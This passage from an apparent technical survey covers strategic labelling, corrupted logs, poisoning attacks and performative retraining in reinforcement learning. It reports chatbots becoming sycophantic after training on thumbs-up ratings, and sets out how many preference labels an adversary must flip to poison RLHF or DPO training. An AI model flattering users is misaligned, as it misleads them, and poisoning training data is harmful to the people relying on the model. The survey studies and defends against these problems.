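Ignoring how strongly people feel can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose 99 of 100 labellers find allergy warnings in recipes annoying and lose 0.01 from each, while one labeller has an allergy and gains 10. Always including the warning would produce a total gain of about 9. The lottery includes it 1% of the time, for a total gain of 0.09. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery of this kind can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. They also calculated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 people. The loss was limited in all four cases because the data contained few conflicts between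 a strong minority and a nearly indifferent majority. They estimated these preferences from ordinary labels, which they assumed were honest.

The result about directions also depends on how the developer uses the labels. Suppose each labeller compares every pair of answers A, B and C once, and the developer picks the answer that wins the most comparisons. This voting rule is called the *Borda count*. Two labellers rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and a third ranks them B, C, A, so A and B win four comparisons each. If one of the first two falsely marks C as better than B, B drops to three wins and A, that labeller's favourite, is the sole winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the incentive to misreport that arises because preference training implicitly aggregates labels by Borda count. So labels that show only directions remove the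 incentive to exaggerate, but a labeller may still misreport a direction if the developer deploys only the overall winner.

### Paying labellers or tracking their accuracy

By charging labellers, a developer can take into account how strongly they feel without rewarding exaggeration. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which inspired COBRA's method for checking sellers, makes each person pay for the harm that their report causes others. In the opening example, the third labeller's exaggeration leaves the other two worse off by 2 in total. She would pay 2 for a change worth 0.5 to her, so she is better off being honest. If she really valued detailed answers at 9, she would pay 2 for a gain of 6.5 and get the detailed answers, which she would not get under the median.

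*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies these payments to learning from comparisons, though for allocating resources rather than training language models. The payments suit resource allocation better because a company bidding for computing time can say how much money that time is worth to it, while it's hard to put a price on a chatbot's political slant. Richer labellers could also afford more influence over that slant, and developers would have to charge people whom they normally pay.

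*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also covers two payment schemes for questions without a known answer. *Peer prediction* pays a labeller according to how well her answers predict other people's. The *Bayesian truth serum* also asks people to guess what others will say, and rewards answers that are more common than the group expected. These schemes work on people who want the money, but a labeller who cares enough about the finished model may give up the payment to influence it.

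If the truth eventually comes out, the developer can reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right. Each driver reports a probability, and the service trains its model on the weighted average. Data from road sensors arrive later and show who was right. If a driver reported $q$ and the outcome was $o$, which is either 0 or 1, her weight changes according to

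$$w\;\leftarrow\;w\left(1-\alpha\,(q-o)^2\right),$$

where $\alpha$ determines how fast weights fall.

Squared error makes honest reporting optimal. A driver who thinks a road is congested with probability 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.4 if she reports 1. Under other formulas, she can gain a lot by misreporting. Hao and Duan give the example of a service that assigns a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, one half for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same driver would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported honestly and 0.6 if she reported 0.8.

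After $T$ updates with $N$ drivers, the service's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate driver by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. The median has no such guarantee, because it ignores how accurate each driver has been, and its excess error can grow in proportion to $T$. But the bound takes a long time to become useful. With 50 drivers and weekly updates, more than five years pass before the permitted excess falls below an average of 0.25 per update, a level the service could guarantee from the start by always answering 50%. In the researchers' experiments, the method learned faster than the bound guarantees, and the most accurate driver ended up with over 90% of the weight.

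This remedy solves a different problem from the one the Pessimistic Median solves. Hao and Duan's drivers want weight or payment and don't care what the model outputs about traffic. But someone who wants to steer a chatbot's political views could earn weight by answering honestly where the developer can check, then use that weight to influence the model on questions the developer can't check.

| Remedy | What labellers want | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
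|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median | A particular policy | Enough labels from each person, covering all policies | Features must be independent, and strong minorities lose |
| Directions only | A particular policy | Labels that don't express intensity | Strong minorities lose |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments | A particular policy, and money | Preferences that people can express in money | Labellers may have to pay |
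| Hao and Duan's weights | Weight or payment | Outcomes that it can check later | Doesn't work for questions of value |

### How much strategic labelling happens

There is good evidence that people misreport to crowdsourcing platforms, but less evidence that they do so to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite research showing that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claim to have certain experience or own a certain device to qualify for better-paid work. They also cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain, which they interpret as an attempt to influence the platform's final forecast. People in Hao and Duan's own model also misreport for money or influence.

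The music experiment by Cen and colleagues comes closer to steering, since listeners pressed "like" and "dislike" more often when they believed that the system learned from those buttons. But each listener was trying to improve recommendations that only she would receive. A labeller who is one of thousands has much less influence over the finished model, and so less reason to try to steer it. The incentive is probably strongest for organised groups and for people with many accounts. The median offers little protection against extra accounts. If the third labeller in the opening example opened two more accounts and reported 3 from each, the median of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 would be 3, and the model would give detailed answers.

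*Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, found mostly innocent motives for giving feedback. People who submitted feedback were mainly concerned with how well the system performed, even though OpenAI had also asked for reports of risks and harms. Someone who wanted to manipulate the system might not admit it in a survey.

Ratings can distort a deployed model even if nobody intends it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users who liked being flattered were presumably giving honest ratings. The new reward was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, but the company concluded that together they had weakened the influence of its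 primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, describes how this kind of distortion can arise. The chatbot's developers trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. Users often did so at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended to rate the chatbot's final answer rather than its clarifying questions, which made long answers look better than useful questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible responses.

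A strategyproof method wouldn't have corrected either problem. It removes the incentive to give false ratings, but these ratings were misleading because of when people gave them and what they were reacting to.

### Labels without a stable preference

The theory so far also assumes that labellers have preferences to report or misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later.

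Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rated similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated answers or prompts on a scale of up to 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for the same dangerous instructions at 100 and 0.

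Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated exactly the same answer twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person probably had no real preference, and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. These shares apply only to the 44 inconsistent cases, not to all labels. The classification also required judgement about whether an answer gave people anything to have an opinion on.

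In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency would not average out over many labellers as purely random errors would. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these labellers would produce a better model.

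Noise and strategic labelling need different remedies. A strategic labeller responds to how the developer combines labels, so changing that method can change her behaviour. A labeller with no opinion has nothing to gain from lying and will give the same arbitrary answers under any method. Better questions or a "no preference" option might reduce this noise.

The median limits the influence of extreme reports, but it can make the problem of random labelling worse because it counts a person with no opinion as fully as anyone else. In the opening example, the net values of detailed answers were −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. If two more labellers pick answers at random, the developer estimates their values as 0. The mean is then −0.3 and still favours short answers, but the median rises to 0 and favours neither kind of answer.

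A developer who kept only the most consistent labellers would be more likely to remove the third labeller when she is honest than when she exaggerates. When she is honest, she prefers detailed answers only 62% of the time, so if she sees the same pair twice, her two labels disagree 47% of the time. When she exaggerates, they almost never disagree.

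## Records that have been deliberately corrupted

A developer often can't tell whether a labeller who gives odd answers wants to steer the model, is clicking at random, or works for a competitor. Corruption models limit only how much of the data someone can alter and leave out motives. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary inspect the finished log and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the records with anything. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the total amount $C$ of the changes, so the adversary can change a few rewards a lot or many rewards slightly. This adversary acts during data collection, and a change at one step can affect the rest of the sequence.

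### Why poor coverage makes tampering cheap

Suppose a log has 10,000 records with rewards of 0 or 1, and an adversary changes 500 of the rewards (5%) from 0 to 1. The average reward rises by 0.05. Now suppose the learner evaluates a policy that always takes an action the logging policy took 10% of the time. The inverse-propensity estimate uses only the roughly 1,000 records with that action and gives each a weight of 10. If all 500 altered records are among them, about half of the records used are corrupted, and the estimate rises by $500\times10/10{,}000=0.5$.

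Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid losses from corrupted records. Suppose a log contains 20 actions equally often. Someone who can alter 1% of the log can alter a fifth of the records for one action, and so raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7. If another action averages 0.6, the learner can't tell whether the first action earns 0.7 or whether it earns 0.5 and someone has altered its records. Whichever action the learner picks, it loses 0.1 in one of the two cases.

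When an adversary alters a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records, a learner with $d$ features and $H$ steps cannot avoid a loss of order $dH\varepsilon$, however many records it has. This holds even if the adversary can change only rewards, and even if the learner decided in advance how often to log each action. In ordinary supervised learning, robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features, but here the learner has to estimate many separate rewards, and the adversary can concentrate on one of them. With 100 features, altering 1% of the records can be enough to make any guarantee worthless.

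### What robust methods guarantee

A standard offline method works backwards from the last step, using regression to predict the total reward that follows each action. Zhang and colleagues replace the regression with a robust version, so a small share of bad records can change the result only slightly. If the data have uniform coverage, meaning they vary by at least $\xi$ in every direction of the feature space, the loss from corruption is at most of order $H^3\varepsilon/\xi$. Since $\xi$ can't exceed $1/d$, the bound is $H^3d\varepsilon$ at best, which matches the unavoidable loss except for the powers of $H$.

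If the data cover only one good policy, the method also needs pessimism, with a larger penalty to allow for altered records. The bound becomes

$$H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the log covers that policy, much as $C_\pi$ did for honest data. The square root makes a large difference. In a one-step problem with 20 features, 1% of the records altered and the best possible coverage, the uniform bound is 0.2 and this one is 2, ignoring constants. Rewards are at most 1, so the second bound is useless until the altered share falls well below 1%.

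The learner also has to know $\varepsilon$, or a good upper limit on it, when coverage is only partial. Suppose 5% of a bank's records are for loan A, all with a reward of 1, and the rest are for loan B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is unaltered, A is better by 0.5. If someone has altered 5% of the log, A may earn 0 every time. A learner that does well on unaltered data must choose A, so it loses 0.5 if A's true reward is 0. An online learner could offer loan A more often and observe the rewards.

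Ye and colleagues give less weight to the records that differ most from the rest, because altering a record does the most damage where data is sparse. How unusual a record looks depends on the weights of the others, so the algorithm recalculates the weights until they stop changing. With $n$ sequences, $d$ features and total corruption $C$, the extra loss is of order $dC/n$, which matches the known lower limit for linear models. With 10 features and a total corruption of 100, $dC/n$ is 0.1 for 10,000 sequences and 0.001 for a million. The algorithm needs the value of $C$ as an input.

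Papers disagree about what the data must cover for this result. Ye and colleagues say the data must cover a single policy, but *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lists the result among those that need uniform coverage. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a bound of similar form for a method that learns a model of the environment, and explicitly assumes uniform coverage.

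Checking coverage is difficult because the learner sees only the altered log. Someone who can replace records can remove examples that a good policy needs, or invent examples that make the log look more complete. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, therefore treat coverage before and after the tampering as separate assumptions. For zero-sum games, their bound on the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the altered log still has the necessary coverage and the adversary has changed only rewards and next states. If only the original log had that coverage, their general bound grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

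Tran and colleagues consider logs with more features than records, where the bounds above give no useful guarantee. If only $s$ of the $d$ features matter, the main term of their bound depends on $s$ instead of $d$, even though the learner doesn't know which features those are. The usual form of pessimism, a separate penalty for every state and action, fails here because each penalty has to allow for all $d$ features, so they penalise the value of a whole policy instead. Their most accurate estimator takes too long to compute for large problems, and the fast alternative has a squared error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

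In practice, robust methods help but remain vulnerable. Ye and colleagues' version for neural networks improved on the previous best method of its type by 104% on corrupted data. But *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that even a method designed for robustness loses much of its performance when the recorded observations are corrupted, or when several parts of the record are corrupted at once.

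### Altered preference labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) applies *trimmed* maximum likelihood to preference data. The learner fits a reward to the labels, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that fit worst, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then chooses a policy pessimistically over all rewards close to the fitted one.

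Trimming works best when honest people mostly agree. Suppose honest labellers would prefer answer A to answer B in 99 of 100 comparisons, and someone flips five of those labels to B. A's share falls to 94%, but dropping the five worst-fitting labels brings it back to about 99%. If opinion is divided, trimming can increase the error. Suppose honest labellers are split 50 to 50 and someone flips ten labels to A, so that A wins 60% of the comparisons. A learner that drops the ten worst-fitting labels removes ten honest labels for B, and A's share rises to 67%. Trimming can therefore remove the honest labels of a minority, which is consistent with the guarantee because it only limits the error to roughly the order of $\varepsilon$.

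With uniform coverage, the loss grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the fraction of altered comparisons. Under two weaker coverage conditions, Mandal and colleagues prove bounds that grow with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$. When 1% of comparisons are altered, these factors are about 0.32 and 0.1.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several agents, with a separate preference label for each agent in every comparison. The learner seeks an approximate Nash equilibrium. The bounds again grow almost linearly with $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage, and with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it. Computing such an equilibrium is impractical in general, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm for a weaker kind, in which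 the agents follow a shared random plan and none gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. As in the other corruption models, an outsider alters the data. The agents have conflicting interests in the game, but they don't misreport their preferences to influence the learner.

One can also ask how many labels someone would have to flip to get a particular policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, answer this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without first estimating a reward. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss on honest data, evaluated at the policy the adversary wants. For training to end at that policy, the flipped labels must cancel $g$. In a simple class of policies, each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the training method.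 The adversary therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 100, fewer than 500 flips can't produce exactly that policy. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so $g$ usually grows with the dataset, and the adversary needs more flips. Yang and colleagues also give tests that can certify that no set of $K$ flips would be enough. They cite a similar result for an adversary who adds false comparisons, whose number must grow in proportion to the original dataset.

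### Certifying a trained policy

Most of these bounds leave out constants and compare the learner with an unknown best policy, so a hospital can't use them to calculate how far altered records could have moved its own system. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) calculate such a number using *differential privacy*. This technique for protecting personal data adds random noise during training so that no small group of records can greatly change the probability of any result.

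Let $\pi$ be the randomly trained policy from the original data and $\tilde\pi$ the one from data with up to $r$ alterations. If the total reward lies between 0 and $b$, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;e^{-\eta}\left(J(\pi)-b\delta\right).$$

Here $\eta$ and $\delta$ describe the strength of the privacy guarantee. More noise reduces $\eta$, and a larger $r$ increases it. If $\delta$ is negligible and $\eta=0.69$, the guaranteed expected reward is about half of the original.

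The same property protects single actions. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and let them vote. Suppose a policy trained this way would choose "brake" in some situation with probability 90%, and the next most likely action with probability 8%. With $\eta=1$, altered data could lower the first probability to 33% at worst and raise the second to 22%, so braking would still win the vote. With $\eta=1.3$, the limits are 25% and 29%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee ensures only that the action stays the same, so it would also protect a bad action learned from honest data.

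In the Atari game Freeway, the method guaranteed that expected reward would fall by no more than half if someone altered up to 7.17% of the recorded games, or about 70 of 976. In Breakout, the limit was 2.05%, or about 75 of 3,648. Liu and colleagues give 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA, an earlier certified method. The two methods' percentages are probably not directly comparable, since 0.008% of 976 games is less than a tenth of one game. COPA also certifies the reward of particular runs of limited length, not expected reward.

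The comparison for single actions is more informative. When the two methods scored similarly on unaltered data, the new method tolerated an average of 58.7 altered games per decision in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were much closer, at 7.6 and 6.6.

With one standard learning algorithm, the noise lowered the average score in Freeway from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9. In Breakout, the highest noise level reduced that algorithm's score from 385 to 268 and another's from 389 to 103. To calculate the guaranteed reward, Liu and colleagues played each game 500 times with the trained policies. A hospital can't try out policies this way, and if it estimated their value from its log, the same altered records could distort the estimate.

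### When altered rewards can't redirect a learner

Some decision problems resist tampering even when the learner takes no precautions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly when this happens in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The learner acts online for $T$ rounds, and an adversary changes the rewards the learner observes to make it follow a target policy.

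The adversary can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$ only if some linear reward function meets three conditions. It must leave the rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged, make those actions strictly the best in every state the policy reaches, and stay within the model's limits on reward size. If no such function exists, the cost of redirecting the learner grows in proportion to $T$. The proof of this last claim uses one standard learning algorithm with no protection against tampering.

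For example, suppose a bank offers small, medium and large loans, and its model assumes that profit changes linearly with loan size. If the medium loan is halfway between the other two in size, its predicted profit is always their average. No linear reward function can make it better than both, so an attacker can't get the bank to settle on medium loans by corrupting a small part of the data. This robustness comes from a limit on what the model can represent, so even with honest data the bank couldn't learn that medium loans were the most profitable if they really were.

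Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues fitted linear models to nonlinear environments and found that the condition predicted well which learners were easy to redirect. However, the guarantee applies only to the linear model. It also concerns one fixed target, and an adversary who would accept any of several policies needs the condition to hold for only one of them. The result doesn't carry over directly to a finished log, where the learner can't collect new evidence.

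### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) suggested that offline learning might be far more robust than the theory implied. The researchers trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on rewards replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Policies trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

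Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and a helpful bias in the data. The recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the longest runs were also the best ones. A pessimistic learner avoids situations outside the data, so it prefers actions that keep a run going, which also keep the robot upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well with wrong rewards if the policies that stay within the data and look good under those rewards are also good under the true ones.

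The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. In most cases, policies trained with wrong rewards were at best about as good as imitation in a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps. Wrong rewards also did worse than true rewards on logs that mixed many behaviours, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways. So a more varied log usually helps, but it can hurt if the rewards are unreliable.

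Later results are mixed. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a learner for insulin dosing deteriorated significantly only when all the reward labels were wrong, and the paper suggests pessimism as a possible reason. But in *DiWA* (2025), every training run with conservative Q-learning failed. The data were recordings of a robot handling objects without a set task, and they contained few successes. An automatic classifier supplied the rewards, and only 41% of the moments it marked as successes were successes. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats good performance with wrong rewards as a reason not to test preference methods on a dataset, since the test wouldn't show whether a method had learned anything from the preferences.

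Random or inverted rewards are a weak test of how well a learner withstands deliberate tampering. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) found that purposeful changes within a limited budget did much more damage than random inversions. Pessimism can keep a learner close to the recorded behaviour, but it still needs the rewards to tell which of that behaviour was good.

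### Limits on the amount or assumptions about the motive

Suppose every customer of a platform adds 0.1 to every rating. Over 10,000 ratings, the total corruption is 1,000. With 10 features, the bound of order $dC/n$ is then 1, the most the learner could lose, and more ratings of the same kind don't reduce it. Yet the learner loses nothing, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change which action looks best. The bound is loose because it also has to cover an adversary who puts the same total where it does the most harm. The sellers who shade every report present the same difficulty, but the platform got a usable guarantee by modeling their motives.

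A model of motives can also fail in the opposite situation, when only a few parties tamper but for reasons the learner didn't foresee. The bank that fully checks slightly more than a third of its files expects to earn almost 2.67 per file, because padding is unprofitable at that rate of checking. That doesn't deter a competitor's agents who pad files just to cause trouble. The bank earns only about 0.33 on each of their files, so if they submit 5% of all files, its average falls by about 0.12. The learner can also be right about the motive but wrong about its strength, as the Kenyan researchers were when they overestimated how much disclosure would harm the standard rules.

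A learner that can verify individual records can estimate how much tampering to allow for, but it should choose carefully which records to check. In the log of 10,000 records with 500 false rewards, a random check of 20 records would find no false ones about 36% of the time. All the false rewards are among the 1,000 records for the rarely taken action, so a random check of 20 of those would miss the tampering about once in a million tries.

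## Retraining when the environment responds to each new policy

Even a log that nobody has tampered with goes out of date when people respond to the policy trained on it, as the bank's did after the switch to quick checks. Many organisations therefore collect a new log under the new policy, retrain on it and deploy the result, and people then respond again. Vo and colleagues try to forecast the response from a single log, whereas repeated retraining uses data collected after people have responded. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study whether this cycle ends and where it leads.

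The word "performative" comes from earlier work on predictions that change what they predict, such as a credit score that affects how people borrow. In performative reinforcement learning, both the rewards and the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process depend on the deployed policy. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner deploys a policy $\pi_t$.
2. The environment responds, and its rewards and transitions become $r_t$ and $P_t$.
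3. The learner records situations, actions and outcomes in the changed environment.
4. It computes the policy that would be best if the environment stayed as it is now, and deploys this policy next.

The last step is an ordinary offline problem in which the logging policy is the policy from the previous round.

### Stable and optimal policies

Let $V(\pi;\pi')$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ brings about. A policy $\pi_S$ is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy in its own environment, and $\pi_O$ is *performatively optimal* if no policy earns more once the environment has responded:

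$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;\pi_S),\qquad \pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;\pi).$$

Retraining on the log of a stable policy gives the same policy back. It may nevertheless earn less than the optimal one, as Mandal and colleagues show with an example that has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. One can think of a platform that recommends two kinds of video to users who get tired of the first. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ pays $0.5-0.2\theta$ and $b$ pays $0.5+0.2\theta$, so the average reward per step is

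$$0.5+0.2\,\theta-0.4\,\theta^2 .$$

The best choice is $\theta=1/4$. Action $a$ then yields 0.45 and $b$ yields 0.55, for an average of 0.525. But a learner that retrains on this log switches to $b$ entirely, because $b$ yielded 0.1 more. Both actions then yield 0.5, so no other policy would earn more if the environment stayed as it is, and always playing $b$ is stable. No other policy is stable, because $b$ yields more than $a$ whenever $\theta$ is above zero. The log from $\theta=1/4$ correctly records what each action yielded, but the learner can't tell from it that $b$ yielded more than 0.5 only because the learner also played $a$.

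The bank's choice between quick and full checks has the same structure. A quick check earns the bank more than a full one whether or not the applicant has padded the file, so every retraining favours quick checks. That policy is stable, although the bank would earn more by announcing random full checks. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in general, optimal points correspond to the leader's best commitment in a leader-follower game and stable points correspond to Nash equilibria.

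### When retraining settles down

Retraining may also cycle between policies. When the platform in the example always plays $b$, the two actions give the same reward, so a learner that breaks ties by mixing evenly moves to $\theta=1/2$. At that policy, $a$ gives a reward of 0.4 and $b$ gives 0.6, so the next retraining returns the platform to always playing $b$.

Mandal and colleagues prevent such jumps with a penalty. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the learner visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later visits discounted. In each round, the learner solves

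$$\max_d\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2$$

over all $d$ that the current transitions allow. The penalty is smallest when the learner spreads its visits evenly. A small change in rewards now leads to a small change in the policy, where it might otherwise have led to a switch from one action to the other.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalised learner in the one-state example moves from $\theta_t$ to

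$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12-\frac{0.02}{\lambda}\,\theta_t ,$$

or to 0 if this is negative. At $\lambda=0.04$, each round halves the distance to the stable policy, and $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and eventually 1/3. At $\lambda=0.01$, the correction is too large and the learner alternates between 0 and 0.5.

| Strength of the penalty, $\lambda$ | What retraining does | Stable $\theta$ | Reward per step when stable |
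|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Alternates between 0 and 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.522 |
| 0.04 | Settles | 0.333 | 0.522 |
| 1 | Settles | 0.490 | 0.502 |
| 4,800 | Settles | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A mild penalty happens to raise the reward here because the optimal policy mixes actions, and the penalty makes the learner mix them too. A strong penalty makes the learner choose actions with equal probability, almost regardless of the rewards.

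The convergence theorem needs an assumption about how strongly the environment responds. If two policies lead to visits $d$ and $d'$, their rewards may differ by at most $\varepsilon_r\lVert d-d'\rVert$ and their transition probabilities by at most $\varepsilon_p\lVert d-d'\rVert$. With $S$ states, retraining then converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

$$\lambda\;>\;\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

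In the one-state example, $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.02, so the theorem requires a penalty $\lambda$ of 4,800. Any $\lambda$ above 0.02 is enough, so the required penalty is 240,000 times larger than necessary.

For 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and transitions that don't respond to the policy, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of about 76,000. If the transitions are as sensitive as the rewards, the required $\lambda$ rises to about two million. Suppose the learner visits all ten states equally often whatever it does, and each state has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. Without a penalty, the learner would always take the rewarded action. With $\lambda=76{,}000$, it takes that action 50.0007% of the time and gets about half the maximum reward.

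Mandal and colleagues also bound how much a learner could gain in the final environment by dropping the penalty and changing its policy. For the same 10 states, the bound is on the order of 316,000, ignoring constants, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. The sensitivity would have to be about 30,000 times smaller for the bound to be informative. The researchers expect a more careful analysis to tighten it.

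Their experiments needed far weaker penalties. In a grid world, one program proposes a figure's direction of movement, and other programs can overrule it at a small loss of reward. The first program retrains repeatedly, and the others respond to each new policy by choosing better options with higher probability, with a parameter $\beta$ controlling how sharply they respond. When one option is better by 0.05, they choose it 62% of the time at $\beta=10$ and 99.995% of the time at $\beta=200$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\lambda=1$, retraining settled when responses were smooth but not at $\beta=200$. The researchers mainly measured whether the policy stopped changing and did not compare its reward with that of the optimal policy, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much reward is lost by aiming for stability.

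With finite data, the learner needs coverage in every round. The policy that would be best for the penalised problem in the current environment must not visit any state and action more than $B$ times as often as the last policy did in that environment. This is the usual coverage condition for a single good policy, applied again after each response. A platform that always plays $b$ violates it as soon as the next policy should include $a$, since its log has no records of $a$. The penalty helps because it keeps the learner trying every action. But the number of records needed per round grows with $B^2/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the distance from the stable policy that the learner will accept, so halving $\delta$ takes 16 times as much data.

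### Environments that adjust slowly

People often need time to notice a new policy and adjust to it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the environment depend on both the deployed policy and its own previous state. In the paper's version of the grid world, the second program's behaviour in each round is a mixture of its full response, with weight $w$, and its behaviour in the previous round. If the learner keeps the same policy for three rounds, 12.5% of the old behaviour remains when $w=0.5$, but 61% when $w=0.15$. A learner that retrains after every round therefore fits its policy to an incomplete response.

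One remedy is to keep each policy for several rounds and retrain only on records from the last of them, but this discards most of the data. Rank and colleagues propose using records from all the rounds since the last retraining, with more from the recent ones. For example, each round might supply 10% more records than the one before, so that three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. The older records come from a slightly different environment, which introduces some bias, but the larger sample reduces noise. The bias is small when the environment changes slowly. In their theoretical analysis, if more than about 91% of a difference between two environments can carry over to the next round, this scheme can reduce the records needed from each round to as little as 9% of what the first remedy requires.

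In simulations with $w=0.5$ and $w=0.15$, the method that reused records settled faster than both the simple delay and retraining after every round, and it used more records per retraining than either. The researchers measured each run's distance from the average of its own last ten policies, which shows how quickly a method settled but not the reward its final policy earned.

Once the learner deploys a new policy, the method stops using the logs from earlier ones. This makes sense for reaching a stable policy, because those logs describe environments that are disappearing. But to find the optimal policy, the learner needs evidence of how the environment responds to different policies, and that evidence comes only from comparing their logs.

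### Searching for the optimal policy

According to Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, all earlier work in this area aimed at stable policies. Their algorithm compares policies in the environments that those policies bring about. It makes two variants of the current policy, one shifted slightly in a random direction and the other in the opposite direction, and measures the reward of each after the environment has responded. The difference gives the slope of the value in that direction. The algorithm averages over many directions, then moves part of the way towards the policy that the resulting slope indicates.

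Suppose the platform in the one-state example plays $a$ 10% of the time. It tries 5% and 15%, gets average rewards of 0.509 and 0.521, and concludes that it should play $a$ more often. A learner retrained on the data logged at 10% would estimate an average reward of 0.48 for $a$ and 0.52 for $b$, and would stop playing $a$.

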